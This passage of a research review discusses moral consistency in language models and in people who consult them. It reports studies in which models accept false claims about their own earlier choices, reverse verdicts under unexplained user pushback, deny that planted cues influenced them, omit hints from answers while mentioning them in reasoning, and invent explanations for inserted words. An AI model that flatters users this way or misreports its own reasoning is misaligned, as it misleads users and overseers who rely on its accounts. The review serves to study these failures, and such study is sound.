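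Some of the misses may not have been inconsistencies. One statement called harbouring immigrants the government had ordered to leave deplorable, and its reversal called it commendable. Someone who considers it merely permissible could consistently disagree with both. But this doesn't easily explain why so many people argued for the reversed view.

Participants also had good reason to trust the form, since it was in their own handwriting and nothing suggested a trick. Those who objected usually assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

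### Telling a model that it chose the opposite

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran similar experiments on people and language models. Both had to choose the better of two AI responses, the kind of comparison developers collect to train chatbots. These choices were about response quality, not moral questions.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses online. After four of the choices, the website displayed the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. Many may have had only a weak preference, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some may also have barely read the displayed response, since their written reasons matched the response they had originally chosen in about 35% of the swaps and the displayed one in 21%.

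Wu then had fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, choose a response and explain why. When a model had chosen B, the user calmly replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made A stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear.

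The models could see their own choice and reasons earlier in the conversation, so Wu repeated the test with models that had given only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance of the user's claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that detection relies on shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring. On this view, a model objects when the user's claim conflicts with the reasons it wrote, and without those reasons it has much less text to compare the claim with.

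This account doesn't fully explain DeepSeek-R1's failures, because R1's letter was still in the conversation and directly contradicted the user. R1 may have treated the message as a request to argue for A, much as models in VAL-Bench argued for whatever belief the prompt gave them.

Six other models still objected almost every time, even when their answer had been only a letter. Wu takes this to mean that they re-read the two responses, but they could also have simply compared the letter they gave with the letter the user named. Either way, these models did not need their written reasons to notice the error. But because the choice was always visible, the experiment can't show whether any model monitors itself other than by reading the conversation.

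A model can compare two of its own moral verdicts by reading them in the conversation, without any special access to itself. This is harder than matching letters because the model has to work out whether a morally relevant difference between the cases justifies the two verdicts, as it would with someone else's views.

### When the earlier answer is missing

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested what models do when they have no record of their earlier answers. They asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm, on a seven-point scale. They then presented each dilemma again with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was 2", always naming an answer the model had not favoured. They counted a model as adopting the planted answer if it now gave that answer a higher probability than its original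 favourite.

In a further prompt, Wang and Koch repeated the planted line and added an argument for the model's original answer. The last column of the table shows how often a model that had adopted the planted answer still gave it after this prompt. The column also includes answers that they planted in other ways, such as by suggesting that some people find them reasonable.

| Model | Adopted the planted "previous answer" | Kept an adopted answer after a counterargument |
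|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 47% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 27% |

Wang and Koch describe the difference in adoption as a difference between older and newer models. This fits the release dates only loosely, since they count DeepSeek-V3.2 as older and Phi-4 as newer, although DeepSeek-V3.2 came out well after Phi-4. Still, GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o.

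Telling the model that the answer was its own made a large difference. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o adopted the planted answer 91% of the time when told it was GPT-4o's own, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) similarly found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer it could see, but that this tendency largely disappeared when the researchers said the answer came from a different model.

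Believing the planted line isn't obviously unreasonable, since it was the only record the model had. People in Hall and colleagues' experiment trusted a false record even though they could have remembered the truth. But a model can also check the line by judging the dilemma again. If it would now answer 6, it probably didn't answer 2 before. This is the closest a model can come to remembering a position that is no longer in its context, but a new judgment is poor evidence of the old one if a change of wording or order would flip the verdict.

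Wang and Koch interpret the surviving answers as a sign of commitment, because the models kept defending positions they had adopted a round earlier. However, the counterargument came in an independent prompt, so the models had no record of having adopted those positions. The prompt repeated the planted line alongside an argument against it, and the models sometimes still followed the line, though most did so in only a minority of cases. The percentages are also hard to compare between models, because GPT-5.4 adopted few planted answers, and those were probably on dilemmas where it had little preference.

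### Yielding to pushback

Many models that corrected a false claim about their choice still gave up that choice when the user disagreed with it. In Wu's test of this, the user correctly stated which response the model had chosen, then said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. Wu left out two other models because of a coding error.

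Some of this may be reasonable, because the models were judging which response was more helpful, and a user's opinion is more relevant to that than to whether a promise is binding. But the user gave no reasons, and an adviser who switches sides nine times out of ten without hearing any is not very useful.

In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models whether behaviour shown in images was morally wrong, then disagreed with their answers without giving a reason. On a set of real photographs, the open models reversed their answers 33.5% of the time on average, compared with 7.3% for the commercial models. GPT-4o reversed its answers 2.5% of the time.

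A reversal in this test doesn't always mean the model sided with the user. On a second set of images, Qwen2-VL-2B reversed 73% of its verdicts, the highest rate of any model. It had first called 73% of the images "not morally wrong" and the other 27% "morally wrong". After the user disagreed, it called every image "morally wrong", including the 27% where the user had disputed that verdict.

A model that rarely changes its verdict when a user disagrees isn't necessarily doing well, because the user is sometimes right. Rabby and colleagues therefore measured how often disagreement introduced an error and how often it corrected one. Models that corrected more of their mistakes under pressure also tended to abandon more correct verdicts.

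Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell helpful from misleading pushback. They gave nine models two-option questions and added a remark that experts or most people favoured the option the model had not chosen. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models do not distinguish moral pressure toward the right answer from moral pressure toward the wrong one.

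The moral result may arise simply because the models' answers were unrelated to the benchmark's moral labels. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the labels only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would give. Every remark challenged the model's first answer, and the label only determined whether the researchers called the challenge helpful or misleading. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers are two random samples of the same answers, so pressure should overturn both equally often.

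GPT-4o agreed with the labels on only 48.6% of the questions, though other studies have found models accurate on clear moral cases. The labels may have been faulty, or the researchers may have introduced errors when they converted the questions to two options. Until someone repeats the test on moral questions that models usually get right, it provides little evidence about whether they can recognise good moral pushback.

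The experiment is better evidence that an unexplained endorsement can change moral answers. Even when a model had been over 90% confident in an answer that matched the label, a misleading remark changed that answer 41.2% of the time on moral questions, compared with 19.3% on factual ones. Models followed both kinds of remark more often when asked to reason first and less often when told to judge independently of any consensus.

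How often a model gives in to pressure depends heavily on the test. GPT-4o mini reversed only 3% to 4% of its verdicts on the images in Rabby and colleagues' test, but followed 62% to 68% of the strongest remarks in Kim and Flanigan's test on moral questions.

Wang and Koch gave models actual arguments and found that models moved a smaller share of the way toward a proposed answer when it was far from their own. When the two answers were at most two points apart on the seven-point scale, models moved 30% to 50% of the way on average. When the answers were four or more points apart, models moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Adjusting for rated persuasiveness changed the result little, which suggests that the arguments for distant answers were not much weaker.

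This pattern protects a model from being talked into extreme views, but a view's distance from the model's own is not a reason to think it false. If a model is badly wrong about factory farming, for example, it may be least likely to consider the correct view.

The number of opponents also mattered. When Wang and Koch had three other copies of a model argue against its answer, the two weaker models usually gave way, and the five stronger ones gave way 41.5% of the time. When one copy argued for their answer and two argued against it, the stronger models on average became more confident in it. The number of identical models that hold a moral view is a weak reason to adopt it, so neither giving way nor becoming more confident is clearly a good response.

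### Explaining why a verdict changed

People often don't know what influenced them. Wu recalls an older experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason.

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* asked models which of two groups to save from death and added a cue in favour of one group, such as a line saying that people in a recent survey preferred saving the young. Some cues backfired, making the model choose the favoured group less often than it did without the cue. The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence their choice and, if so, whether it had succeeded.

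In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. A cue counted as backfiring only if it produced a statistically significant shift in the opposite direction to the one intended. Backfires made up 17.7% of all significant shifts in the rescue task and 10.5% in a test of social bias. The 78% figure comes mostly from GPT-5.2. The only other model with results in this part of the study, DeepSeek V3.2, had far fewer backfires and admitted in 92% of them that the cue had affected it.

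It is hard to tell how many of GPT-5.2's denials were false. Suppose a cue raises the share of runs in which a model picks one group from 50% to 70%. Of every 70 runs that end in that choice, about 50 would probably have ended the same way without the cue. The model could truthfully deny any influence in those 50 runs, or about 71% of the 70, even though the cue affects its choices overall. Some of the 78% must be false, but they may be a minority. A better test would check whether a model admits influence more often for cues that have larger effects.

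Sometimes a model's reasoning mentions an influence that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the model mentioned it in both its reasoning and its answer 58.8% of the time. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 62.7% of cases where using it would be unethical. The study identified mentions by searching for keywords, so a mention doesn't prove that the model understood the hint's effect. But a user who reads only the answer could miss a clue to why the model's verdict changed.

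Models also invent explanations for words they did not choose. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, asked 19 open-weight models simple factual questions and replaced every "the" in their answers with an unrelated word as they wrote. The models often became incoherent, and the substitutions measurably disturbed their predictions of the next words. Yet models stated that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they did comment on the odd word, they usually blamed a typo or the user's question, or claimed to have put it there on purpose. For example, when Gemma 3 noticed "scarf" in its answer, it said it was trying to be playful.

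A model has little reason to suspect that someone is editing its words as it writes, so it could hardly be expected to identify the true cause. But it could have said it didn't know where the word came from. Participants in Hall and colleagues' study made the same kind of mistake when they assumed they had misread the survey.

Accurate explanations matter more if models need not always be consistent. *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper, argues that a model may depart from consistency when it has recognisable moral or contextual reasons and makes them transparent. This standard is sensible for a person who changes their mind about a promise after learning of an emergency. But applying it to a model requires knowing that the reason the model gives is what changed its verdict, rather than a plausible justification it produced afterwards.

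### Asking a model to criticise its own answers

A developer could also ask a model to look for its own mistakes. In *Oops, Did I Just Say That?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version for moral advice called suggest-critique-reflect, in which a suggestion is followed by a critique of it and then a reflection on both. They aimed to replace the difficult judgment of whether advice is unethical, which often needs a human expert, with an automated check.

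A model that gives advice and then condemns it has contradicted itself. Ma and colleagues reported 109,824 unethical suggestions from seven models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also used the same process to repair suggestions from ChatGPT and Llama-13B as the models produced them, and reported valid repairs for a considerable number.

The total is weak evidence of how often the models gave bad advice unless one knows how many of the criticisms were justified. Asking a model for a critique, like asking it for contradictions, can produce false alarms. A model can also miss an error for the same reason it made it. If its advice wrongly treats every promise as binding, for example, its critique probably will too.

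*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes moral self-correction without outside feedback as effective but superficial. It cites earlier work in which models gave better answers when prompted to correct themselves, while their internal representations of immorality barely changed. The original mistake may return when nobody asks the model to review its answer.

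Self-criticism can even make a bias worse, as it did in Lee and colleagues' tests of omission bias. This may be partly because the model knows the first answer is its own. Since models are more willing to revise answers they think came from another model, it might help to put the answer in a new conversation without saying who wrote it. In a similar approach, Rabby and colleagues had the model judge the image again without seeing the argument with the user, and found that this substantially reduced yielding to the user.

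None of these methods checks for conflicts between answers to different questions. Finding those requires collecting a model's verdicts from separate conversations and checking whether they can all be true. This is ordinary contradiction detection, with the same risk of false alarms. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues instead used a model's judgments of its own arguments to train it, which changes the model and not just a single answer.

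## Studies of people who reflect on their moral views with a model

Suppose a model correctly tells someone that their three claims about factory-farmed meat can't all be true. The person might reject the moral principle, doubt the factual claim, stop buying the meat, or decide that the model has misunderstood them. To know whether such a conversation helps, researchers would have to find out which of these responses people choose, and whether they respond differently when the model reports a contradiction that isn't real.

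No published experiment seems to have had a model tell people that their own moral or political answers conflict and then recorded which belief they gave up. In recent preprints, models often argue with people or question them about politics, but apparently none of the studies takes this approach. Such a study may have appeared elsewhere. For now, the evidence comes from philosophical proposals, experiments with models that ask questions, and experiments on how people respond to a model's moral advice.

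### A Socratic assistant

In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a virtual assistant that would question people about their moral judgments instead of telling them what to do. Lara developed the idea under the name SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021). The user suggests an answer to a moral question, and the assistant asks about the facts behind the answer, the meaning of its terms, the logic of the argument and how the view compares with the main ethical theories. If the questions reveal a possible error, the user can explain why it isn't one or revise the answer.

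With the claims about meat, the assistant might ask whether the user realises that the first two rule out the third, without saying which claim to give up. In *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems*, Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2023) propose a similar process, in which a person and an AI system work towards reflective equilibrium together.

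Lara's main argument for having the assistant ask questions is that this protects the user's autonomy. Other philosophers had suggested assistants that take a user's ranking of values and recommend what to do. Lara objects that users can accept such a recommendation without understanding how it follows from their values, and so would not learn to decide better themselves. Answering questions is supposed to give people practice that they can use later on their own. Testing this would require measuring people's reasoning after they stop using the assistant.

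*AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) discusses the objection that people who start with the wrong values might only become "more consistently wrong". In the meat example, someone could restore consistency by deciding that animal suffering doesn't matter. Volkman and Gabriels think the objection is easy to overstate because it assumes that clearer thinking wouldn't help such people improve. But the objection does show that a tester shouldn't count every repaired contradiction as a moral improvement.

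They also argue that inconsistency can be good, and give the example that killing in self-defence breaks the rule "do not kill" but deserves a different judgment from killing for gain. But self-defence is an exception to the rule rather than an inconsistency, so the example is better understood as a warning about assistants that read rules too strictly.

### Can the assistant stay neutral?

Lara wants SocrAI to have no moral values of its own beyond standards of good reasoning, so that people reach their own views. Volkman and Gabriels reply that the real Socrates had a point of view, and that a neutral questioner would be too shallow to teach practical wisdom. They prefer several AI mentors trained in different traditions, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, which would argue with the user and with each other.

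An assistant that looks for inconsistencies in people's moral views may be unable to stay neutral. To say that two verdicts conflict, it has to decide that the cases don't differ in any morally relevant way. For example, if it tells someone they can't accept withdrawing treatment while rejecting lethal injections, it has taken a side on whether killing is worse than letting die. It could avoid this by asking the user what the difference is, but it would still have to choose which pairs of verdicts to ask about.

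One of Lara and Deckers's examples shows how easily an assistant can unintentionally favour one moral theory. Their assistant would challenge a user who defends one action because it serves everyone's happiness and another because it respects a person, regardless of the effect on happiness. It would ask for a higher criterion that makes the two judgments coherent. But someone who agrees with Ross that there are several basic duties can hold both judgments without such a criterion. The assistant would have found a tension, but by asking for a higher criterion it would push the user towards a single master principle.

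People's values also change. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) criticises earlier proposals for overlooking this and the fact that people often don't explicitly hold or recognise their own values. If a model compares what someone wrote about promises last year with what they say today, it may wrongly flag a change of mind as a contradiction.

Lara concedes that many users would find the questioning unpleasant and that only people who already want to examine their lives may be willing to take part. People paid to complete an online study may therefore respond differently from people who choose to use such an assistant, which limits what experiments can show.

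### Experiments with models that ask questions

The largest experiments of this kind concern politics. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious US policy issues. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), which appears to be the registration, describes a model that asks open-ended questions about a participant's position and gives no opinions of its own.

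The first experiment was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. According to the registration, the researchers planned to compare five groups of 300 people. One group talked with the Socratic model. The others wrote a paragraph defending their view, talked with a model about their feelings, had a model correct their grammar, or waited for two minutes, about the expected length of the Socratic conversation. Participants gave their position on a scale from −5 to 5.

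People with extreme positions became more moderate after the Socratic conversation than after writing alone or talking with either of the other models. The second experiment compared the Socratic model with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Participants with extreme views again became more moderate, and also gave more to causes associated with the other party. The effect was largest for abortion. A month later, the effect had lasted in some cases but not others.

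None of this shows that participants discovered contradictions in their views. An analysis of the conversations linked the moderation to thinking more about other perspectives, not to better arguments. If participants had been finding and fixing contradictions, their arguments would probably have improved too. The effect was also concentrated among people who started with little confidence and were easily influenced by political elites. Some of them may have moderated their views because they took the questions as a hint that they should.

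Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a conversation with a model improves a later discussion between people. They assigned 1,173 Americans to 391 groups of three to discuss public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid or police use of facial recognition. Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

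- talking with Gemma 4 31B, which had instructions to stay neutral and help them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and explore opposing views;
- answering written questions on the same three subjects alone;
- watching an unrelated video.

The researchers then scored the quality of each group's discussion, including how well people justified their claims, how respectfully they treated counterarguments and how hard they tried to find agreement. Groups that talked with the model scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 puts the average group that used the model above about 62% of the video groups.

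The comparison with solitary reflection is the more informative of the two because both groups considered the same questions, so the benefit seems to come from the conversation itself. The improvement came mainly from groups whose members disagreed about the policy. Gemma also scored the discussions, which is a weakness because people who had just talked with it may have picked up phrases that it rates highly. A comparison with a Gemini model and human checks of 108 messages reduce this concern.

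People who had talked with the model also reported more empathy for their opponents. They tended to change their opinions before the group discussion, while the others tended to do so afterward. But Li and colleagues did not ask the model to compare a person's beliefs with each other, and the quality score did not measure whether those beliefs were consistent. Someone could justify a claim well and treat everyone with respect while contradicting something they had said about another policy.

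### Moderation without a contradiction

Models can moderate people's views without asking people to examine them. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to persuade Americans and reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, an effect that lasted a month. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 US adults chat with a bot about a polarized topic such as gun regulation. Bots that gave counterarguments left people with less extreme views than a bot that discussed a nonpolitical topic. When the bot also accepted other views and asked questions, participants felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

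Becoming more consistent can make a person's view more extreme. Suppose someone opposes abortion because they believe a fetus has the same right to life as a child, but accepts it when the pregnancy results from rape. If they can't find a morally relevant difference between the cases, they might drop the exception, which would make their view more extreme, or weaken their claim about the fetus, which would make it more moderate. Either change removes the inconsistency, but an experiment that counts only moderation as success would record the first as a failure.

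Conversely, a person's position can become more moderate but fit their principles less well. For example, someone might move from 5 to 2 on a policy scale after a friendly conversation while keeping every principle that had led them to answer 5. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record the principles and factual beliefs behind a position as well as the position itself.

### Advice with and without reasons

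Experiments on moral advice suggest that many people don't check much of what a model tells them. If a model wrongly reports an inconsistency in their views, it might therefore do more harm than if they checked carefully.

In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 American participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, which ChatGPT had written in December 2022. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" instead. They also removed the argument from half of the versions, leaving only the recommendation.

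| Source given for the advice | Argument included | Called pushing right after advice to push | Called pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | no | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, to which the argument added almost nothing. Most people normally say that the stranger should not be pushed, but at least 70% said the opposite after a few lines of advice. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because Krügel and colleagues counted only participants who could later identify both the advice and its source, and people who had ignored the advice may have been more likely to forget it.

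*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) likewise reports that over 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after a model argued against it. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that people incorporate only 20% to 30% of others' advice. The two figures measure different things, because the first is the share of people who reversed and the second is how far people typically move towards advice.

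Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts instead of trolley dilemmas, which are unfamiliar and might therefore make people unusually willing to take advice. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. British participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, and GPT-4o wrote the advice.

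In the first of three studies, 189 people read advice that the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher. Those who read selfish advice answered about 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but advice attributed to the philosopher was no more persuasive.

In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out an "AdviceAI" and then answered the same dilemma again with its advice. For half of them, the AI had first given absurd advice on other problems, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants for a group project. The published estimates imply that selfish advice then moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the AI's earlier advice had been helpful or absurd.

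The third study gave 663 people selfish advice and varied the reasons for it. A recommendation with no reasons, followed by a restatement of the dilemma, moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with sensible reasons did not have a significantly larger effect. Advice with absurd reasons, such as that underpriced laptops might become sentient and feel unappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's advice, adopting a view because the model recommends it, as long as the advice seems good enough.

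The study leaves open whether good reasons make a difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the published figures imply that sensible reasons moved people about 10 points, 3 more than no reasons (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to 7). Reasons could therefore have doubled the effect or added nothing. The restated dilemma also mentioned the extra $100, the main reason to sell the laptop online, so people who read it may have been thinking about that reason for themselves.

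Even so, a recommendation without reasons clearly changed people's answers in both sets of experiments. People may also misjudge how much it influences them. Participants in the third study mostly said that the advice had not affected their answers. Those who read sensible reasons reported more rethinking than those who read none, but their answers did not change significantly more.

### Would people accept a spurious contradiction?

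These results make it plausible that people would often accept a contradiction that isn't there. Few spurious reports are as obviously wrong as one about a sentient laptop. For example, "You said that lying is wrong, but you would lie to your dying mother" sounds reasonable unless the person remembers having said "usually wrong". People often fail to notice when someone swaps their moral answers for the opposite ones, so they may also miss a dropped word. In the earlier example with 50 statements, most of the reported contradictions were spurious, so even an occasional failure to check could lead someone to abandon a sound belief.

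People may also resist a reported contradiction more than they would resist advice about a laptop, because the report suggests that they have made a mistake and they may defend themselves. They can also check the report more easily than they can check a verdict, because the claims are their own. Someone who thinks about whether lying is always wrong, or only usually, can reject the spurious report without knowing any moral philosophy. But defensiveness could also lead people to reject real contradictions, which would make the model less useful without making people better at distinguishing real contradictions from spurious ones.

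### An experiment that would tell these apart

Researchers could start by asking people for several principles, factual beliefs and verdicts on cases, and how confident they are in each. They would also need to ask about exceptions, so that everyone agrees on what "lying is wrong" means. Independent reviewers could then look for sets of claims that can't all be true and sets that only look contradictory. Only people with at least one set of each kind would continue. Otherwise, people who received reports of real contradictions might differ from those who received reports of spurious ones.

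The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups:

1. The model reports the real contradiction.
2. The model reports the spurious one as if it were real.
3. The model reports no conflict and asks the person to reread both sets.

Everyone could then revise any of their statements. Suppose 60% of the first group, who got a true report of a contradiction, revise the set the model pointed out, and 50% of the second group, who got a false report, do so. In the third group, who got no report, 10% revise each set after rereading it. A true report would then raise revisions by 50 percentage points and a false one by 40, so most of the effect would come from being told that there is a contradiction, whether or not there is one. If only 15% of the second group revised the set, people would be checking the reports well.

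A study would need about 385 people in each of the first two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller study could easily find no significant difference and leave it unclear whether people can recognise a real contradiction.

Half of the reports could include an explanation and half could only name the conflicting statements. If people evaluate the explanations, they should accept more of the real contradictions and fewer of the spurious ones, since a bad explanation can help them spot the misreading. If explanations raise acceptance of both equally, they probably just make the model sound more convincing.

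The researchers should also check whether the revised claims are consistent, and which claim each person changed. We might expect someone reasoning well to give up the claim they were least sure of. If people instead tend to give up whichever claim appears last in the model's response, the response is influencing their choice, even if it never recommends a belief. Randomizing the order of the claims would reveal this.

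A later test without the model would show whether the changes last. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used this kind of design to study persuasion. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with a model programmed to favour either deontology or utilitarianism, and later judged them alone again. Waiting until after the later test to tell the second group that their contradictions were spurious would leave them believing in the meantime that they had contradicted themselves. The researchers could instead tell them straight away and follow up only the other two groups.

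## Whether training for consistency improves moral judgment

When a model gives opposite moral verdicts on the same case, at least one is wrong. Training for consistency corrects a mistake if the model keeps the right verdict, but if it keeps the wrong one, it will be wrong every time.

### Merging many people's views

A language model learns from many authors who disagree with each other. In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) argue that this can make a model inconsistent even if every author is consistent. Suppose three people consider the claims about factory-farmed meat:

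| | Causing serious suffering for minor pleasure is wrong | Buying factory-farmed meat does this | Buying it is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
| Cleo | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each person avoids the contradiction by rejecting a different claim. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so a model that adopted the majority view on each claim separately would accept all three. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It led Christian List and Philip Pettit to prove the first of many impossibility theorems about merging judgments (Mongin, 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*).

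Merging people's views can't explain every inconsistency. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so majorities can accept two directly contradictory claims only if someone accepts both. So merging alone doesn't explain why a model reverses its verdict when a tester lists the same options in a different order.

The contradiction in the table also depends on requiring yes-or-no answers. A model could instead give each claim a probability of two thirds, matching the votes. Those probabilities are coherent, because each claim would have a one-third chance of being the false one.

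### A model that revises its own beliefs

Betz and Richardson tested their theory on 120 groups of simulated authors. These simulated authors wrote in an artificial language that could only compare two of 200 items at a time, such as which of two tennis players is taller. Each had a consistent ranking. The researchers trained a new model on each group's texts, then hid the word for "taller" or "shorter" in a statement and recorded the probability the model gave to each word.

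When most authors had expressed a view on a statement, the model's degree of belief was close to the share who accepted it. Groups whose merged views were more inconsistent tended to produce more inconsistent models (a correlation of 0.54). Some models failed up to a fifth of the checks on whether their beliefs about three items were consistent.

The researchers then had each model revise its beliefs by a process inspired by reflective equilibrium. In each of 600 rounds, they prompted the model with statements it strongly believed, had it continue the text, and trained it on the continuation. Because the model had learned to draw inferences, it sometimes wrote a conclusion that it had previously considered unlikely. Training on that conclusion made the model believe it more.

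In one set of groups, the share of failed checks fell from about 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the researchers' original texts brought no comparable improvement, so the gain probably came from the models' own inferences. But some of the failed checks may have reflected reasonable uncertainty. The researchers counted a failure whenever the degrees of belief in the two least believed of three incompatible statements added up to more than 1. By that rule, the coherent two-thirds probabilities above would fail. A companion paper repeated the analysis with probabilities and, according to DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, also found that a model needed this self-training before a newly learned fact changed its related beliefs.

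The experiment could not test whether the revised beliefs were truer, because its rankings were random and had no correct answer. With moral views, the process might favour popular claims over true ones, since it starts from whatever the model believes most strongly. A model trained on the writings of a slave-owning society might resolve the conflict between slavery and human equality by giving up the belief in equality.

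Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of when a model becomes more accurate by making its answers fit together. They define coherence as the joint probability of all the model's answers, with each answer's probability depending on the ones before it. Roughly, they prove that favouring coherent answers gives a good guarantee of accuracy if the original model closely approximates the source of the correct answers. They define accuracy as agreement with that source, so if the source is what most people say about a moral question, the guarantee only covers agreeing with most people.

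### Rewarding good moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues expected that a model that learned to argue better about ethics would also judge better. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, on the 156 dilemmas from novels that had passed their logic check. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts. The training repeated these steps:

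1. The model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the assigned framework.
2. The same model compared all 28 pairs of arguments for quality, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. The researchers used these results to estimate the strength of each argument, and subtracted a penalty for length.
4. They adjusted the model to make it more likely to write arguments that scored above the average of the other seven.

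To estimate strength, they used a formula that allows for ties. If arguments i and j have strengths sᵢ and sⱼ, the probability that i wins is:

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν e^(sⱼ))

The number ν is greater than 1 and controls how common ties are. If ν is 2 and the arguments are equally strong, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third.

The model was a fairly good judge of arguments before training. It agreed with human raters on 78.5% of pairs of human-written arguments, counting only pairs where it preferred the same argument in both orders. Training made its own arguments more direct. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often, whichever framework it argued from.

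The researchers then tested the trained model's moral judgment on other material. They also gave the untrained model four chosen examples of good answers in the prompt to see whether it could improve without training.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed its verdict when the options changed places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
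| Sided with both narrators of a conflict (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Identified the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | no comparable test |

Training more than halved the reversals, but the model was no less sycophantic, accepted the user's framing more often and did worse on fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without making better moral judgments.

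Their results support that conclusion, though some of the measures are only loosely related to moral judgment. Recognising the moral of a fable mostly requires interpretation, since a reader can identify the intended lesson and still think it is bad advice. The drop of 3.1 percentage points is statistically significant, but it may show that the model got worse at reading stories rather than at moral judgment.

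The sycophancy test uses the paired stories from ELEPHANT, so it is partly a test of consistency. Training may therefore have improved consistency across the order of options without improving consistency across points of view.

The rate of accepting the user's framing depends heavily on which model scores the answers. In the table, the models scored their own answers. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, the rate rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. Because the figures differ so much, they are a poor measure of how often the model accepted a framing it should have questioned, but training increased the rate under both scorers.

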